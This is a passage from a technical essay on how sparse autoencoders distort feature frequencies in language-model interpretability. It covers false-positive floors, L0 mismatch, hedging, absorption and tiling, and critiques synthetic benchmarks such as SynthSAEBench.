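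Chanin then built two of the damaged versions from a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

As in Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiment, the shuffle leaves the firing-rate histogram unchanged, but the causal editing score falls sharply. Like probing and automated interpretability, the histogram depends only on the encoder.

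The random SAE has the same mean firing rate as the original, about 0.76%, but its firing rates may be spread differently. It uses a single threshold for all latents, while the original has a separate threshold for each, ranging from 2.6 to 16.8. Chanin does not report a histogram of firing rates for either SAE.

### Is the argument circular?

Korznikov and colleagues chose a log-uniform distribution to reflect the long-tailed activations found in practice, citing Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs. If SAEs distort feature frequencies, synthetic data that copies their histograms will contain the same distortion. An SAE trained on such data might well produce a realistic histogram, but this would not show that the features of real models have the planted frequencies.

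The objection is sound, but it only rules out using a resemblance between synthetic and real histograms as evidence about real features, which none of these papers does. Measuring recovery does not require any resemblance, because the experimenter compares the SAE with features known to be in the data. The experiment with constant p does not draw on SAE histograms either, and three of the four designs failed it.

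Some planted distributions are not based on SAE measurements. *SynthSAEBench* justifies its Zipfian default by citing power laws in natural data, though one of the three works it cites is about SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* points to the uneven frequencies of concepts in web training data. Neither paper shows that a network's features have the same frequencies as the words or concepts in its training data, but apart from that one work, their evidence is independent of SAEs.

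Circularity does affect the headline percentages, because they depend heavily on how many rare features the experimenter plants, and that choice was based on SAE histograms. Suppose an SAE recovers every feature with a rate above 0.026 and none below. With Korznikov and colleagues' lower limit of 10⁻⁵·⁵, it recovers 9% of the features. With the same cut-off, it would recover about 21% if the lower limit were 10⁻³ and about 6% if it were 10⁻⁸. The cut-off is a better summary, although it too could move if the other features became more or less common.

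### Are the planted ranges too narrow?

The frequencies in *Sanity Checks* span 4.3 powers of ten. The widest range in *Beyond SAEs* is about 3.3, and the range in *SynthSAEBench* is 2.9. Real features may well span more. Histograms from real SAEs are a questionable standard for the reasons just given, but word frequencies in text offer another. The earlier idealised vocabulary of 50,000 words spans 4.7 powers of ten. Only its 176 most common words are at least as frequent as the rarest features in *SynthSAEBench*, so a feature for any other single word would be too rare to appear in the benchmark.

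A wider range of feature frequencies does not always make synthetic data harder for an SAE. With 12,288 features, widening the range from a single value to more than three powers of ten doubled TopK's score. Easy tests are usually defended as still informative. *SynthSAEBench* presents itself as a lower bound, on the grounds that an SAE that fails on simple, ideal data is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect that more realistic data would only be harder. It is plausible that many other kinds of complexity do make the data harder.

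A second, practical reply is that rare features need enormous numbers of samples. The rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* fire about 100,000 times in 200 million samples, whereas a feature with a rate of 10⁻⁷ would fire about 20 times. Giving it 100,000 firings would take a trillion samples, which would take about 39 days to generate at the benchmark's speed of 300,000 per second. This explains the narrow range of feature frequencies. The benchmark can still test how SAEs handle common features, but it can't show what the latents that fire least often in a real histogram represent.

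The objection applies less to Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. Its range of feature frequencies is close to that of the idealised vocabulary, and its SAEs already miss most features at frequencies well above the lowest. If even rarer features were planted, the SAEs would probably miss those too and still find the same common ones.

Even small changes in frequency can matter, however. Chanin repeated the benchmark tests after halving all the planted rates and after raising them by half. The higher rates are only three times the lower ones, which is about half a unit on the histogram's axis. One check used features that the SAEs had no room for, so a good probing test's scores on them should not track SAE quality. The correlation was 0.13 with the lower rates, 0.23 with the standard ones and 0.73 with the higher ones. Chanin's explanation is that when these features fire often enough,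 a probe can detect them through latents for correlated features. The two modified versions used only nine SAEs each, including the controls, so the exact figures are uncertain.

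## How an autoencoder alters the frequencies it was given

A latent can have the right direction for a feature and still fire at the wrong rate. Its rate rises if it fires when the feature is absent and falls if it fails to fire when the feature is present. Synthetic data make both errors measurable.

### From a feature's rate to a latent's rate

Suppose that a ground-truth feature fires on a share p of samples and that the latent tracking it fires on a share q. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Both p × recall and q × precision equal the share of samples on which the two fire together, so

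q = p × recall / precision

A latent fires as often as its feature whenever its precision equals its recall, even if both are low. If both are 0.5, for example, half of the latent's firings occur when the feature is absent.

The same rate can be written in terms of false positives. If φ is the share of samples without the feature on which the latent fires anyway, then

q = p × recall + (1 − p) × φ

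Take a feature with p = 10⁻⁴ and a latent with a recall of 0.9 and φ = 10⁻³. In a million samples, the feature fires 100 times and the latent catches 90 of these firings. It also fires about 1,000 times without the feature. Its rate is therefore about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times too high, and its precision is only 8%. With the same recall and φ, other features fare as follows:

| Feature's rate | Latent's rate | Ratio |
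|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 101 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1,001 |

False positives set a minimum firing rate for a latent, however rare its feature is. The features' frequencies span four powers of ten, but their latents' firing rates span only one, and the latents for the three rarest features fire at almost the same rate.

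The floor can differ between latents. One source of false positives is superposition, where feature directions overlap slightly, so every active feature adds a little to the pre-activations of latents that track something else. A sum of many small contributions is close to Gaussian, so the earlier formula Q(t/s) gives a rough value for φ, and small differences in threshold or spread produce large differences in φ. For features much rarer than the floor, the histogram then shows how false-positive rates vary between latents and gives almost no information about the features.

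Two things limit the distortion. First, the average floor cannot be much higher than the mean firing rate, which was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the earlier example with 49,152 latents. Second, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, restricts the ratio q/p to between F1/(2 − F1) and (2 − F1)/F1. A latent with an F1 of 0.88 has a rate at most 27% above its feature's, and one with an F1 of 0.5 is off by at most a factor of three. Only latents that detect their features very badly can be off by a factor of ten or more.

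### How L0 moves the floor

In *SynthSAEBench*, raising an SAE's L0 increases recall but lowers precision. The 4,096 most common features in the benchmark have a combined L0 of about 25. If each of an SAE's 4,096 latents tracks a different one of these features, the identity above implies that the average of recall/precision, weighted by the features' rates, is the SAE's L0 divided by 25. This average rises from about 0.6 to 1.8 as the SAE's L0 goes from 15 to 45, the range that the benchmark covers.

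At an L0 of 15, the latents can detect at most 60% of these features' firings. At an L0 of 45, at least 20 of the 45 firings on an average sample must be false. Each of the 4,096 latents therefore fires falsely on at least about 0.5% of samples on average, which is slightly more than the rate chosen for the rarest of the 4,096 features.

An SAE's firings can change considerably while its directions barely change. In *SynthSAEBench*, when the L0 of BatchTopK SAEs rises from 20 to 25, their average F1 for firings falls from 0.82 to 0.73, but the average similarity between learned and true directions is almost the same (0.753 and 0.757), so a researcher who checked only the directions would miss the change.

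The same trade-off appears in a real language model on a task where the right answer is known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma Scope SAEs for latents that detect a token's first letter. These latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. How often a "starts with S" latent fires therefore depends on the SAE's L0, even though the share of tokens starting with S stays the same. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 also varied by letter.

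Better SAE designs may reduce these errors. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher had Anthropic's model Claude redesign an SAE for the benchmark. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and then to 0.97, matching supervised probes. At an F1 of 0.97, a latent can fire at most about 6% too often. In the comments, the researcher suspected that Claude had over-optimised for this one synthetic model and planned to test the design on other synthetic models.

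Low L0 also produced latents that fired far less often than any planted feature. At an L0 of 15, some latents in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs seemed dead but fired very occasionally. The rarest planted features each fire about once in 2,000 samples, or some 500 times in the million samples tested. The almost-dead latents cannot be accurate detectors of rare features, because the data contain no features that rare. This shows that SAE training alone can create ultra-rare latents, as Bricken and colleagues believed it had done with the ultralow-density cluster. It doesn't settle the dispute over that cluster, because the early SAEs used an L1 penalty, and SAEs of that kind didn't have this problem in the benchmark.

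### Merged features in narrow SAEs

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied what happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Its simplest experiment has one latent and two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. The latent learns f₁ alone when the features fire independently, but mixes in some of f₂ when they are correlated. The paper calls this mixing hedging.

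A short calculation shows why. Suppose that 20% of samples contain only f₁, 5% contain both features, and the rest contain neither. Let θ be the angle by which the latent's direction leans from f₁ towards f₂, and let the encoder and decoder share that direction. The expected squared error is

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points exactly along f₁ has an error of 0.05. Tilting it about 13 degrees toward f₂, so that it contains 0.24 times as much f₂ as f₁, reduces the error to its minimum of 0.038. In the experiment with these rates, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁.

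The effect on the firing rate depends on how the features are related. In all four versions of the experiment, f₁ fires on 25% of samples. The paper reports the directions that the latent learned, and the rates in the last column follow from the set-up:

| Share of samples with f₂ when f₁ is present | When f₁ is absent | What the latent learns | Latent's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | f₁ | 0.25 |
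| 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some f₂ | 0.25 |
| 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂, if the L1 penalty is weak | Up to 0.325 |
| 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ | 0.25 |

The mixture can make the latent fire more often only in the third case, because f₂ sometimes occurs alone and can then activate the latent. These extra firings raise the L1 penalty, and a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. The penalty did not prevent mixing in the second and fourth cases, where the mixture causes no extra firings. A latent can therefore mix features and still fire exactly as often as one of them occurs.

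Hedging does more to the histogram by omission. The feature f₂ has no latent of its own, so its rate appears nowhere.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift, subtracted the shift that random directions would give, and compared the result with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. Hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than those with an L1 penalty, as expected from the third row of the table.

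### An L0 that does not match the data

Features can also merge when every feature has a latent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five features that each fired on 40% of samples, for a true L0 of 2, and correlated the fifth feature with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly. They then started another SAE from this perfect solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and four of its latents took on part of the fifth feature.

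A larger experiment used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with firing probabilities that fell steadily from 0.345 to 0.05. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although these probabilities add up to slightly less than 10. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. Latents that fire often are therefore not necessarily more reliable. False positives mainly distort the rates of rare features, but too low an L0 does the most damage to the latents for common ones.

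With 50 latents, the mean firing rate is 0.10 at an L0 of 5, 0.22 at 11 and 0.36 at 18. The histogram's mean more than triples even though the planted frequencies are the same in all three cases.

Reconstruction error does not reveal the problem, because selecting for lower error would favor the trained SAE over one with the correct feature directions. With both limited to an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88.

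The final L0 doesn't guarantee a good result either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE while lowering L0 from 20 to 11, and another while raising it from 2 to 11. Both ended with the same mean firing rate, but the first learned the right features, while many latents in the second stayed wrong. The similarity between decoder directions is more informative, because latents that share mixed-in features point in similar directions. In the toy data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. From this measure and from probing results on Gemma-2-2B, they concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

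### General features absorbed by specific ones

Absorption needs a hierarchy of features, such as "starts with S" and "short". Both features are present whenever the word "short" appears, and an SAE could fire a latent for each. It can fire one fewer by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder of the "short" latent and not firing the "starts with S" latent on that word.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features and four latents. A parent feature fired on 25% of samples, and the other three features on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features, the child, could fire only together with the parent, the parent's latent stopped firing on samples that contained both. Its precision stayed at 1 but its recall fell to 0.8, so it fired on 20% of samples instead of 25%. The child's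 latent still fired at the correct rate of 5%, although its decoder now represented both features.

Their proof uses a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. The parent's latent has the encoder direction f₁ − δf₂, and the child's latent has the decoder direction f₂ + δf₁. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. On samples with both features, the parent's latent has a value of 1 − δ and the child's has a value of 1, so the expected L1 cost is

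0.05 (2 − δ) + 0.20

This falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. But weak and strong firings count equally toward the firing rate, so it stays at 0.25 for every δ below 1 and drops to 0.20 when absorption is complete.

In real models, absorption may often be partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired weakly alongside the child on samples where the parent had its normal strength of 1, and did not fire when that strength fell to 0.75. When the child could occasionally fire alone, the parent's latent still fired on the shared samples, but at about two-thirds of its usual value, a change that a firing-rate histogram would not show.

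The effect on the rate can add up when a general feature has many children. Suppose that 1,000 words start with S and follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, and that every word with its own latent is fully absorbed:

| S-words with their own latent | Share of its firings that the "starts with S" latent keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 500 | 9% |

As the SAE gets wider and more words get their own latents, the general latent's firing rate would fall tenfold, with no change in the text or the network. The Gemma Scope results are consistent with this direction, with more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. In one SAE, a latent with an F1 of 0.81 for words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for "short" did. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly,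 which made up the difference. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent removed most of its effect on the model's spelling of the word.

Changing the width of an SAE reduces one of two distortions, hedging or absorption, but worsens the other. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and is worst in narrow SAEs, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and is worst in wide ones. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smaller groups of latents are in effect narrow SAEs and hedge more.

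### Splitting and tiling

An SAE can also split one feature among several latents. In a Gemma Scope SAE, for example, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". Each fires less often than a single latent for the letter would.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models how far such splitting should go. It assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i fires with probability p_i and n_i latents represent it with an average loss of L_i(n_i), the total loss is

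Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

The best SAE divides its N latents among the features so as to make this sum as small as possible.

One latent can perfectly represent a discrete feature, which is either on or off, so a second latent adds nothing. Giving feature i a latent reduces the loss by an amount proportional to the feature's frequency p_i, so an SAE with N latents should cover the N most common features. If p_i is proportional to i^−(1+α), doubling N doubles the number of features found, and the loss falls as N^−α.

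Some features vary continuously, like the day of the year, whose values could lie on a circle. An SAE can divide the circle into short arcs, one per latent. If the feature is active on a fraction p of samples and n latents cover the circle without overlapping, each latent fires on about p/n of samples. A feature with a rate of 0.1 could then appear in the histogram as 100 latents with rates of 0.001. In the paper's experiments with ReLU SAEs fitted to points on a circle, adding latents kept reducing the loss until there were dozens of them.

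Suppose now that every feature is continuous and that its loss falls as n^−β. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, which requires

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α < β, γ is below 1, and a wider SAE uses a steady share of its latents for new features. If β < α, γ is above 1, and most of the added latents go to common features. This is the slow-growth case mentioned earlier, in which the number of features found grows only as N^(1/γ) and the share of latents used for new features falls towards zero.

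One continuous feature is enough to cause this. In the paper's simulation of an SAE, only the most common feature is continuous, with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β (about 0.05, by the condition for the best division). With 100 million latents, the SAE found only three million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the continuous feature. If the tiles don't overlap, each of these latents fires about a hundred-millionth as often as the feature. On a histogram, they would look like a huge number of extremely rare features, even though they all belong to the most common one.

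Whether real SAEs tile features this way depends on the shape of the features. The circle has a fixed radius, so the feature always has the same strength. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2 in the paper's experiments, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about 2d latents for a feature with d dimensions. That is enough for a pair of opposite latents on each axis, like the pairs among dense latents. Each of these latents fires on up to half of the feature's samples, so its rate is about p/2 at most, however wide the SAE is.

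Fixed thresholds probably explain the change. Suppose a latent fires when the activation's component along the latent's direction exceeds 0.95. It then fires within 18 degrees of that direction at strength 1, within 62 degrees at strength 2, and never at strength 0.5, so it can't isolate one narrow arc at every strength. The same levelling-off appears in the paper's ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, both of which have fixed thresholds. TopK may behave differently because its threshold varies with the pre-activations.

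The paper describes varying strength as more realistic, and it found little sign of massive tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Latents that tile the same feature should have very similar decoder directions, but few latents had a neighbour with a similarity near 1. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, all the neighbours with a similarity above 0.97 were dead. Less extreme tiling may still be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and Rager, 2026) found that SAEs mix the two solutions, with some latents spanning a whole feature and others covering parts of it. The latents for a single feature could then have very different firing rates.

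### Reading a power law back

If the features are discrete and the SAE learns each one accurately, the histogram directly shows a planted power law, down to the N-th most common feature. This should also hold approximately for the common features that an SAE detects well, because an F1 near 0.9 allows only a small error in firing rate on a logarithmic axis.

Autoencoders recover rare features less well than frequent ones. In the synthetic data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, every design recovered mainly the most frequent features, so the firing rates of many other latents do not measure how often any planted feature occurs.

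Tiling can change the exponent over the whole range. Under the allocation model, a latent for feature i fires at a rate of p_i/n_i, which is proportional to p_i^(β/(1+β)). With β = 1, features whose rates span six powers of ten have latents that span only three. The number of latents at each rate changes too. For planted frequencies with α = 0.5, which corresponds to a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the model gives:

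| How features tile | Latents in a tenfold band, relative to the band above it | Zipf exponent a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| No tiling | 4.6 times as many | 1.5 |
| β = 1 | 2.2 times as many | 3 |
| β = 0.5 | Equally many | None |
| β = 0.25 | About a fifth as many | None |

A reader who doesn't know β can't recover the planted exponent. A slope that suggests an exponent of 3 could come from discrete features with an exponent of 3 or from continuous features with an exponent of 1.5.

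A power law in the latents' firing rates also doesn't imply that the features' frequencies follow one. Suppose 40 features each fire on 10% of samples. The SAE gives ten of them one latent each, ten of them 10 latents each, ten of them 100 each and the last ten 1,000 each, and each feature's latents split its firings evenly, without overlap. The histogram then has 10 latents at a rate of 0.1, 100 at 0.01, 1,000 at 0.001 and 10,000 at 0.0001. The number of latents grows tenfold with each tenfold drop in rate, as Zipf's law predicts, although every feature is equally common. The example is contrived, but it shows that inferring the features' frequencies from the latents' firing rates requires evidence about how latents correspond to features.

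*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* ranks the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing rate and finds slopes of −0.74 for the one with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with about 32,000. It infers an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if latents and features correspond one to one. But its formula makes the slope −(1 + α), which would give α values of −0.26 and −0.43, and the model requires α to be positive. The paper also warns that absorption, tiling and latents for combinations of features could distort the slopes. The steeper slopes that Peter and Søgaard fitted, from −1.00 to −1.20, would put α between 0 and 0.2. Their curve dropped sharply among the rarest latents, where a common false-positive floor would have flattened it, so something else must dominate there, such as rare features with low recall or latents that are dying.

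A direct test would plant several exponents and estimate each one from the latents' firing rates. The data in *Beyond SAEs* suit this test because they have four exponents and a feature's strength does not depend on its frequency, so the effects of rarity can be separated from those of weakness. However, the published recovery scores compare directions, not rates. The planted L0 is at most 60, but for most designs the paper tried k = 60, 90 and 120 and reported the best result. At k = 120, the latents fire at least twice as often in total as the features, so a test of firing rates would have to keep k at the planted L0.
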